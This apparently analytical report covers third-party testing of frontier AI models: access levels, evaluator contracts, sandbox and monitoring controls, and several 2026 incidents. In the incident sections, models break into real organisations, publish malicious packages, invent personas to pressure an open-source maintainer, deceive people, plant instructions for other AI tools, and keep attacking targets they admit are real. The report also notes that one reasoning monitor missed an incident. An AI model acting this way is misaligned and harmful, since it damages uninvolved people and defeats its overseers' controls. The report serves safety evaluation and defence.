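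METR accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, which protects its independence better than a promise that payment won't depend on results. Critics still question it. AFP reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, pointed to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. People who know enough to test frontier models have often worked with those who build them, so a rule against all personal ties would exclude many of the best candidates. Publishing the ties and using several testers seems more practical.

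A shared fund that the labs pay into but don't control would deal with the money problem. It would deal with the access problem only if the people running it also chose the testers. Otherwise a lab could pay its share and then invite whichever qualified group had caused it the least trouble.

Most nonprofit evaluators are small. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of groups that got little attention until labs began asking for their help in autumn 2026. METR's staff now have to cover assignments at both Anthropic and OpenAI. When they and a colleague from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they had six days on site and had AI agents do much of the reading. Government institutes struggle to recruit because of pay. According to Haven's *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (2024), leading AI researchers in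 the private sector can earn nearly a million dollars a year, far more than a government agency usually pays.

Accenture could supply many more people than METR, but it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. The tester with the most staff therefore also has the closest commercial ties to the lab. A government that wants many independent tests will probably have to pay for them.

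### What the agreements allow

The agreements between labs and government institutes are voluntary, so an institute cannot use them to order a lab to delay a release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, agreeing to share models for testing before and after release. Haven listed the questions these memoranda left open, including how much information the companies would provide and what would happen if a test found a safety problem.

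Several labs pledged in 2023 to give the British institute access to their models, with mixed results. By June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so, according to Haven, but it was uncertain whether OpenAI had provided any model before release. The arrangements have since become more useful. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers, and details of how the safeguards worked and where they had failed.

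Contracts with private testers and nonprofits usually have to settle confidentiality too. A lab has good reason to withhold details that might reveal trade secrets or explain how to defeat a safeguard, but readers may need the same details to judge the risk. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that confidentiality caused disputes during negotiations in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

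A contract can let the lab remove specific secrets without letting it rewrite the tester's conclusions. The tester should also be able to say that something is missing and whether it matters. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report*, stating that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers can't check such a statement, but it would damage METR's reputation if a later leak proved it false.

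### The pledges to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's. They can watch how a model develops during training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

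Anthropic has kept the pledge with one evaluator so far. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had received access and could publish their assessments without prior approval. Anthropic's other arrangements were more limited and at an early stage. It planned three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier need approval to publish, while those in the second see more and can publish without approval. Only the third tier gives evaluators access like an employee's.

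OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, the same week that California sued the company over what the state's Attorney General called a loss of control of its models. The evaluators are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which studies how AI systems behave) and Goodfire (which studies their inner workings). The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI's terms compare with Anthropic's as follows.

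| Lab and evaluator | What the evaluator gets | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Company hardware, office space and roughly the internal access of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, for six people | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
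| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for six people over four months | OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to and can request redactions |
| OpenAI and METR | Saved versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run; the scope of a second assessment is still open |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Selected models and OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour, over six weeks | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
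| OpenAI and Goodfire | Access to study models' inner workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. An employee can usually ask any colleague a question and read internal discussions, but thezvi notes that these evaluators have no access to OpenAI's Slack, its internal messaging system, and can speak only to certain people. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of the evaluator's team. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

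OpenAI can reasonably defend some of the limits. It calls this a first phase and worked out the procedures with the evaluators, who agreed to them. It may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, so readers at least know where to be suspicious.

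The rule on interviews also depends on employees being willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account and told CNBC that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

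The four OpenAI assessments will cover alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend, and the safeguards during training and internal use. The results may help predict whether a model under test will take an out-of-scope action. They will not measure how well a model can hack, so OpenAI still needs testers such as Irregular and the government institutes for an outside view on whether the next model has reached Critical.

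The evaluators also cannot delay a release under the terms the two labs have described. They must rely on persuasion and on publishing their findings, which gives them some influence if their report comes out before the release and much less if it comes out months later. A lab could strengthen the arrangement by promising not to release a suspected Critical model until each tester has delivered its main findings, and by publishing any disagreement along with its own decision. Testers would then have some influence over the release date, and the lab would remain responsible for the release.

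### The three access levels

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, AL1, AL2 and AL3, to give concrete meaning to "appropriate" access in the EU Code of Practice. They based the levels on existing practice, earlier research and discussions with experts.

With black-box access, a tester can send the model requests and read its responses. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model produces an answer and some ability to train it further. White-box access gives the tester access to the whole model, including its activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

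| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box access before release, including saved versions from training, helpful-only versions and chain of thought; the tester can switch classifiers off | Fine-tuning (further training) on the tester's own data; the probability of each possible next word; the classifiers' responses | All activations and other internal values; fine-tuning towards any goal the tester sets; the classifiers themselves |
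| Information | Outline of the training data, system prompt (the model's standing instructions), short statements about internal test results, and details of safeguards | Tool settings and a detailed account of the lab's test methods | Full internal test reports and transcripts, breakdown of training data, and exact filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
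| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, when the release depends on the result |

Some labs have given outside testers less than AL1, the lowest level. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run existing tests, but hardly enough to design new ones or fix a test that failed because of a software error. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outside testers more than that.

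At AL2, a tester can briefly fine-tune the model on examples of exploits and see whether its hacking improves. A big improvement would suggest that the ordinary tests had underestimated the model, and that somebody who stole it could get more out of it. The tester can also use the probabilities to find near misses. If the model gives the correct next step of an attack a 20% chance but usually picks another, the tester can see this without running the whole attack many times.

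AL3 helps most if a model may be sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. A tester with access to the activations can look for internal signs of sandbagging that the model's answers may not reveal. The evidence that this works comes from models with public weights, and as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Even METR's access at Anthropic excludes the model's architecture, which full access to the activations would partly reveal.

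Under Charnock and colleagues' criteria, a suspected Critical capability calls for AL3 because it is a step change and the release may depend on the result. A first test would probably work better with AL2's access to the model plus AL3's full internal reports and longer testing time. The reports show which attacks the lab already tried and where the model nearly succeeded, so the tester can start there. White-box access can follow if the model does suspiciously badly or if the outside results contradict the lab's.

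The levels allow such mixtures, but one kind of access doesn't fully replace another. For example, thousands of pages of internal reports don't make up for giving testers only five days, because nobody can read them and also run tests in that time.

The labels can also cause confusion. Hurel and colleagues borrowed all three for their own framework, but put the raw chain of thought and the system prompt at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues put them at AL1. A contract that promised only "AL1 access" could leave a tester without the raw chain of thought, so contracts should list each item the tester will receive.

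### How a test can miss a capability

Testers need a version of a model without safeguards to measure what it can do. Anthropic's public filters blocked every run of its simulated cyber operations, so a tester with only the public version would have scored the model at zero and learned nothing about what someone could do after stealing the model or getting round its filters.

Even with the classifiers switched off, the model itself may refuse. If it refuses halfway through an attack, it gets the same score as a model that didn't know how to continue. Using a helpful-only model removes most of these refusals, and seeing the chain of thought helps the tester recognise the rest. The tester should then repeat some of the work with all safeguards on to find out how much protection they provide.

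The next limit is computing. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a token budget caps how much a model can do in one attempt. Breaking into a realistic network may take hundreds of steps, including many dead ends. UK AISI measured the effect of this budget in early 2026 with simulated attacks on a corporate network and an industrial control system. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign that the gains were levelling off. A low score on a small budget may therefore only mean that the tester stopped too soon.

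Testers also need enough attempts to avoid missing a capability. Suppose a model succeeds at some attack 30% of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance that three attempts all fail is 0.7³, or 34%. With ten attempts, it drops to 3%. In general, if the model succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | Missed in 3 attempts | Missed in 10 attempts | Missed in 30 attempts |
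|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 3% | Under 0.01% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

The low success rates matter because an attacker may need to succeed only once. If failed attempts go unnoticed, an attacker whose model works 5% of the time can keep trying. To have a 95% chance of seeing such a model succeed at least once, a tester needs 59 attempts. At 100 million tokens per attempt, a single task takes 5.9 billion tokens, which a small nonprofit may be unable to afford unless the lab provides the computing for free.

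Ten failures in a row don't prove that a model can't do a task, because a model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail all ten attempts about one time in 20. A careful tester would report only that the success rate is probably below about 26%.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts often aren't. If the test environment lacks a program the model needs, all ten attempts may fail for that reason, and so would another 50. The tester then has to read the records, fix the environment and start again, which is one reason 20 days are much better than five.

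With a fixed budget, a tester also has to choose between longer attempts and more attempts. A billion tokens allows 100 attempts of 10 million tokens or ten of 100 million. If the attack normally takes 40 million tokens, all 100 short attempts will fail, while the ten long ones have a fair chance. It makes sense to begin with a few long attempts to see how far the model gets, then use the rest of the budget to repeat those that came close.

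Even a generous test covers only the targets its designers thought to include. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative about untested settings.

### The Access–Risk Matrix

Whatever a lab shares to improve a test is also something the tester could lose or misuse. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could carry out a cyberattack with a helpful-only model. Hurel and colleagues developed an Access–Risk Matrix for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It rates how much each type of access contributes to each type of security risk.

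They developed it in three online workshops between October and December 2025 and in separate consultations, with 39 experts in total from labs, testing organisations, government and elsewhere. Participants and other specialists then reviewed drafts. A "high" rating means the access is a main route to the harm and the attack would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access makes the harm meaningfully easier, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The table below gives some of the most important ratings for a hacking test.

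| Type of access | Theft of the model | Bypassing its safeguards | Use for real attacks | Accidental exposure | Access that continues too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending requests and reading answers | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
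| Test data and results | Not rated | Medium | Low | High | Not rated |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ability to change a model, which includes fine-tuning, is the most dangerous type of access overall. A lab therefore takes on a new kind of risk when it moves a tester from AL1 to AL2, where fine-tuning is allowed. It can reduce the risk by running the fine-tuning on its own servers, so that the weights stay there, and by deleting the altered version afterwards.

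The ratings are rough judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They are based on published research, reported incidents and expert opinion, with little direct evidence from outside tests. In one of the closest real cases, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023, and the full model, including its weights, appeared on a public file-sharing network. Google, which has an interest in how much access labs must give, supported Hurel and colleagues' project. The matrix also leaves out government regulators and models with public weights.

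A lab with a suspected Critical model should raise some of the ratings, which Hurel and colleagues expect users to adjust to the context. The matrix gives a medium rating to the risk that somebody with ordinary request access will use the model for real attacks. That may suit an average frontier model with its safeguards on, but "high" seems more appropriate for a helpful-only Astra, because a tester who can send it requests has a tool that can break into hardened targets.

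The matrix also focuses on harm that people cause by stealing a model, misusing it or making mistakes with it. Hurel and colleagues mention models that misbehave on their own but don't rate that risk. A lab that relied on the matrix alone could protect its model from dishonest testers and still have no protection against the model breaking out of a tester's computers.

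## Security controls for running dangerous cyber tests

Before a lab gives an outside tester a model capable of hacking, it usually switches off some of the model's safeguards. The tester's own computers then become the main barrier between the model and everyone else. The lab knows best how capable the model is, and unless it shares what it knows, the tester may build a test environment that was strong enough for last year's models but is too weak for this one. The lab therefore has to provide security requirements along with the model.

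Cyber tests are more likely than most to go wrong because they reward models for persistence and for finding creative ways around obstacles, and because testers run them many thousands of times (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

### The controls OpenAI named

In its warning about Astra on 7 August, OpenAI listed the controls it was introducing for its more capable models. It didn't define them, but their usual meanings are:

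- isolated testing environments, which have no route to the organisation's other computers;
- restricted network and tool access, so that the model can reach only the addresses and programs the test needs;
- stronger protection and encryption of the model's weights, so that a thief has trouble copying or using them;
- extra monitoring and detection, to notice when a model or an intruder does something unexpected;
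- sandboxed execution, which means that any program the model runs starts in a sandbox.

OpenAI's monitors for Astra's tool use read the model's chain of thought and alert security staff to review and interrupt risky activity.

The lab can protect the weights by keeping them on its own servers and letting the tester query the model remotely. The other controls depend mostly on whoever runs the test environment, which is why OpenAI promised to recommend controls to its testing partners for riskier tests.

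OpenAI appears not to have published those recommendations. It released a guide to trustworthy outside evaluations on 28 May (Ellis, 2026, *OpenAI Outlines Playbook for Third-Party AI Model Evaluations*), but that was before the summer's accidents and the Astra warning. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of how it works with outside testers. The review was to cover how to agree on a test's scope, when to allow internet access or lower the safeguards, and what to expect of testers on isolation, login details, monitoring and stopping a test. The recommended controls probably cover many of the same topics.

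SecurityWeek reports that new monitoring standards are mandatory at OpenAI whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation.

OpenAI may have sent its recommendations to testers privately, which would keep its promise. Publishing them would still be better, because a new testing company or a government institute in another country could use them too. Attackers would learn little from general rules such as keeping the test network closed. Anthropic has published its own rules in full.

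### UK AISI's incident of 25–28 July

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network that mimics a real organisation's computers, with one the institute already used. Staff ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in total. The models had to break into simulated systems and retrieve a hidden piece of data, an exercise known as capture the flag. Staff switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the models access to the open internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. They ran the models inside virtual machines (simulated computers) to separate them from the institute's other systems.

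Models took 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they install. It invented several people to press the maintainer of a real open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

Mythos 5 also sent deceptive messages to real people and planted instructions meant for other AI tools. No model broke out of its virtual machine or attacked UK AISI's systems. The institute has found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only someone's alertness prevented it.

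On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers from a test system. Staff began reviewing the model's activity within minutes, and within about an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. But the alert came late. The out-of-scope actions had begun on 25 July, and nobody had set up monitoring to watch this evaluation as it ran.

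UK AISI gave several causes. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a mistake in the prompt led the model to conclude that the task had no solution within the permitted scope. The mistake doesn't explain every case, because in some other runs the model had the instructions it needed and still went out of scope. According to OpenAI, the institute had told the models which networks they could attack and named several systems they couldn't, but hadn't told them how they could use the internet. The institute had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, weaker models and admitted that it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough.

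UK AISI had some warning before the incident. On 21 July, it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praises the institute's 35-page technical report on the incident but asks why, four days after these disclosures, it began a test with open internet access without better live monitoring. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, found it "entirely unsurprising" that models with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. The criticism of the set-up seems fair, and UK AISI largely accepts it, but the set-up doesn't explain why one model misbehaved so much more than the others.

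UK AISI promised to:

- build detailed network controls into its cyber ranges, as it already had in all its other evaluations;
- require staff to justify internet access each time;
- monitor evaluations live and block out-of-scope actions as they happen;
- check that each task is correctly described and has a solution within scope.

It also began searching its older tests for similar behaviour and had scanned around 40,000 records when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In an update on 1 October, UK AISI reported that it had changed the security of its frontier evaluations and that some of the work was unfinished.

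### Why Mythos 5 carried on

On 23 October, UK AISI published an analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes the method. Researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would cause harm. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but Mythos 5 attacked as often as before. When asked, it often agreed that the attack would be harmful, then attacked anyway. In its chain of thought, it tended to treat real targets as simulated.

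Anthropic published a separate analysis the same day, for which it restarted several models from one point in the record of the incident. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of its replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Because all the models started from the same situation, the gap is good evidence that Mythos 5 itself contributed to the incident, but a single starting point can't show how often it would begin an attack in other situations.

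Telling Mythos 5 the truth about its target didn't stop it. Clear limits in the prompt may work better on other models, but the test network has to contain the model even if it ignores those limits.

### How often to expect an accident

Ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%, included an out-of-scope action. If each of another 20 runs had the same independent chance of one, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.082)²⁰, or about 82%. At that rate, testers would need to design the controls for even a small test on the assumption that something will go wrong.

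The average hides large differences between the models. The table gives the same calculation for each of them.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share | Chance of at least one in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 44% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | No useful estimate |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 82% |

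The other five models had no incidents in 44 runs, but their true incident rate could still be 6%. At that rate, 44 runs would pass without incident about one time in 15.

The runs were not independent either. UK AISI found that the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours, most of them part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. In another case, an agent publicly offered to cooperate with others working on the same challenge. It also left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. An accident in one run made accidents in later runs more likely. Runs also shared faults, such as the mistake in the prompt.

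The calculation changes if runs share a fault. Suppose that half of all batches of 20 runs contain a fault that gives every run a 16% chance of an accident, while the other half carry no risk. The average is still 8% per run, but the chance of at least one accident in a batch drops from about 82% to just under 50%. However, an accident would show that the batch is faulty and that further accidents are likely. A tester who sees one out-of-scope action should therefore stop all the related runs, as UK AISI did, not just the run in which it happened.

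### The tests run with Irregular

Irregular's tests were supposed to have no internet connection, but a misconfiguration in the company's test environment let models from four labs reach the public internet. *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* (The Business Times) reports that Irregular attributed all the breaches to the same issue and had told the labs in late July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the labs then disclosed the breaches separately, up to seven weeks apart.

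| Lab | What happened |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four incidents over seven runs. Models broke into several organisations' systems, and in one case deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed |
| OpenAI | A model broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional target |
| Meta | A model still in development broke into another organisation's system |
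| Google | Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May and stopped each time |

The alignment assessment that Anthropic published in September describes the incidents at Anthropic. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes those at Meta, and Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* describes the three incidents at Google.

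The open connection did the most damage when combined with other mistakes. In tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the fictional target shared its name with a real company or website. The prompts for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models also stated that the model had no internet access. A model that then found a live website with the target's name had some reason to treat it as part of the exercise. In Anthropic's four incidents, the prompt didn't state which systems were in scope, so the model couldn't check whether the website was one of them.

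Irregular was responsible for the environment, and it told The Business Times that it had fixed all known issues on its side. The Record quotes Zack Korman, who runs the security company Embroidery, as calling Irregular's public explanation "such an embarrassing post-mortem". A professor named Woodward objected to where Irregular placed its statement that it had no evidence of a breach of its customers' systems. That statement covers the labs, which were Irregular's customers, but not the organisations that the models broke into, which had no part in the test.

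The labs share responsibility, because they supplied models without cyber safeguards and didn't confirm that the environment was closed. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. In spring 2026 it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but in that effort it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. Anthropic generally checked only a sample of the records after a test finished.

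One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and nobody noticed it until August. If Irregular or Anthropic had reviewed that test promptly, they would probably have found the open connection before the later incidents. In July, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of cyber tests and found the other three incidents but missed this one, which it found while gathering records for METR's independent investigation. It then searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found no further cases as serious.

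The three incidents from the first search involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 runs. This rate isn't comparable with UK AISI's 8%, since the tests were different and UK AISI counted actions that were less serious. Still, a lab that ran 100,000 independent tests at Anthropic's rate would have about a 99% chance of at least one serious incident.

### Whether the models were at fault

Google told reporters that the Gemini incidents did not involve misalignment, because the model stopped once it detected it had broken into real services. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Google saw no need for a public announcement, since its safety checks had worked as intended.

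Anthropic also played down the models' part at first. In July, it described its incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, saying it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now also blames two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task despite possible harm.

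Anthropic's evidence also makes Google's explanation less reassuring. An internal Anthropic research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When researchers restarted it from points in the record of that run, it continued the attack in most replays. A model that stops itself once may not do so next time, so testers can't count its stopping as a security control.

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened, whatever the models did, if the environments' networks had been closed as intended. Better behaviour from the models would have made the incidents less harmful.

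### Anthropic's halt and its conditions for resuming

In late July, Anthropic halted outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. The halt lasted "several weeks", according to Reuters, and Anthropic announced on 31 August that the tests had resumed. Anthropic paused its own cyber tests only briefly.

During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger sandboxes and used unreleased models to look for weaknesses in those sandboxes.

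Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run the test in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation. The only outside connection is to the model's API, the channel through which the tester's software sends it requests. The keys that unlock the API stay outside the sandbox.
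- Have the model look for ways out of the sandbox before the real test, under close human supervision and without internet access. It must stop and report if it finds one.
- Confirm that the challenge has a solution.
- State in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed, and where the network limits are.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end the run if it goes out of scope.

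Anthropic wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If a model has been told it has no access but finds a working connection, it may treat the internet as part of the simulation, since that would explain the contradiction. An instruction still applies even if someone has left the connection open by mistake.

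The practices apply in full to partners who run cyber tests with their own software and don't apply to customers who use models with normal safeguards. Anthropic also follows them internally, but it didn't explain how it would check that outsiders do, so a careless tester could agree to them and change little.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the earlier incidents. The new live monitors caught them reliably. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the test, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor is safer if it gives more weight to the model's actions. In a test with a closed network, for instance, any connection to a public address is a violation, whatever reason the model gives.

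### Realism and containment

Closing the network makes a test less realistic, because real attackers use the internet to download tools, read manuals and look up newly published flaws. A model that could break into a system with internet access may fail without it, and the lab would then underestimate the risk. UK AISI allowed internet access for this reason, and its incident report describes the practice as common in frontier evaluations.

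Testers can recover much of the realism by copying the necessary tools and manuals into the closed environment. They will overlook some things, but they can check the records of failed runs for what was missing, add it and try again. This takes time and staff, which small testing teams may not have. It still seems better than open internet access, which could affect maintainers and companies that never agreed to take part in the test.

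A tester who wants to know whether a model would attack outsiders can simulate the outsiders too, as UK AISI later did with Astra. When Anthropic recreated parts of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so their behaviour doesn't establish what they would do to real people. Simulations are more reliable for measuring skill, because a working attack on a faithful copy of a system would probably work on the original.

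Anthropic allows some exceptions. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. For a suspected Critical model, it would make sense to start with the network closed and allow limited access only if the results suggest this could change the rating. The tester would then let the model reach a short list of approved addresses for a few runs, with somebody watching. The tester should report the test conditions with the score, since a model's failure without internet access is weaker evidence of safety than a failure with it.

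### A checklist for labs and testers

Whoever controls a part of the test should generally be responsible for securing it. The tester controls the environment, while the lab controls the model and can refuse to supply it. The following division of duties draws on Anthropic's practices and on the failures of summer 2026.

| Stage | Duty | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Tell the tester how capable the model is and which controls it requires | Lab |
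| Before | Keep the weights on the lab's own servers | Lab |
| Before | Close the network and verify this before every evaluation | Tester |
| Before | Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under supervision | Tester |
| Before | Confirm that the task has a solution within scope and that no target shares a name with a real organisation | Tester |
| Before | Write the limits into the prompt as instructions | Tester |
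| Before | Approve each request for internet access or reduced safeguards | Lab |
| During | Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live | Tester |
| During | Prevent each run from using anything that earlier runs left behind | Tester |
| During | Watch the requests that reach the model for signs of an attack outside the test | Lab |
| Stopping | End a run automatically at the first out-of-scope action and alert a person | Tester |
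| Stopping | Stop all related runs, isolate the machines and save the records | Tester |
| Stopping | Cut off access to the model if the tester doesn't respond | Lab |
| Afterwards | Tell the lab, and any other lab that uses the same environment | Tester |
| Afterwards | Search earlier tests for the same fault | Each for the records it holds |
| Afterwards | Decide when the model may return to testing | Lab |

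The lab should see proof that the tester has closed the network, such as the results of trying to connect to the internet from inside it. A signed promise would not have prevented the Irregular incidents, because the tester thought its environment was closed. The lab could also spot-check the environment.

Testers may object to the lab monitoring their requests to the model. An evaluator that wants to surprise the lab with its own methods loses some independence if the lab can read every prompt, and a government institute may be using classified material. As a compromise, the lab could run an automatic monitor that looks only for signs of attacks on outsiders and shows staff nothing unless it raises an alarm. If that still reveals too much, the tester could run its own monitor, staffed by people who didn't design the test.

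A lab has less control over a government institute than over a company it pays. OpenAI and Anthropic can't tell UK AISI how to run its computers, but they can keep the cyber classifiers on for it until it meets agreed conditions. They should publish those conditions, because otherwise a lab could use security as an excuse to keep out a tester whose findings it fears.

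## What outside tests of Astra and Mythos found, and how to read them

Outside testers have examined how well Astra and Anthropic's Mythos models can hack, and whether the models attack systems that a test puts off limits. On each question, a tester reported results for Astra that seem to contradict OpenAI's. The conflicts come mostly from differences in how the tests worked, which the headline scores don't show.

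### Irregular's results

Irregular's main test, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each challenge has a goal that the tester can verify, such as altering a text message on a phone. The model has to discover a zero-day or exploit a known vulnerability in a realistic configuration, because the challenges contain no planted flaws.

Astra solved 86 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular had sorted the challenges by how difficult it expected them to be.

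| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the predictions are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. Seven Elite challenges are also too few to establish a limit. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving each would fail all seven about 6% of the time.

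Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and databases. One flaw, in a widely deployed open-source database, let anyone with network access to the server run commands on it. Irregular reproduced the flaw in several release lines, including the latest. Astra also found that, on an up-to-date phone, an app with permission only to read text messages could change or delete them.

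Irregular also ran ten long, multi-stage attack scenarios. Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, up from 27% for Sol, and solved nine of the ten at least once. On a third set of shorter tasks, it always succeeded at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but scored only 52% at avoiding detection, about the same as Sol's 51%. Astra was much better than Sol at breaking in but not noticeably better at staying hidden, which is good news for organisations that watch their networks closely.

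Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

### OpenAI's results against hardened software

OpenAI's own security experts did see such attacks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra had to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in widely deployed, hardened software. The experts supervised the model for safety and checked its results, but they could not give it ideas or steer its research.

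Astra needed 29 hours to build an exploit chain that broke out of a browser's sandbox. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official stable release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

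Both sets of results can be true, for several reasons:

- OpenAI and Irregular tested different targets. A model may be able to break into one hardened browser and fail against another hardened product.
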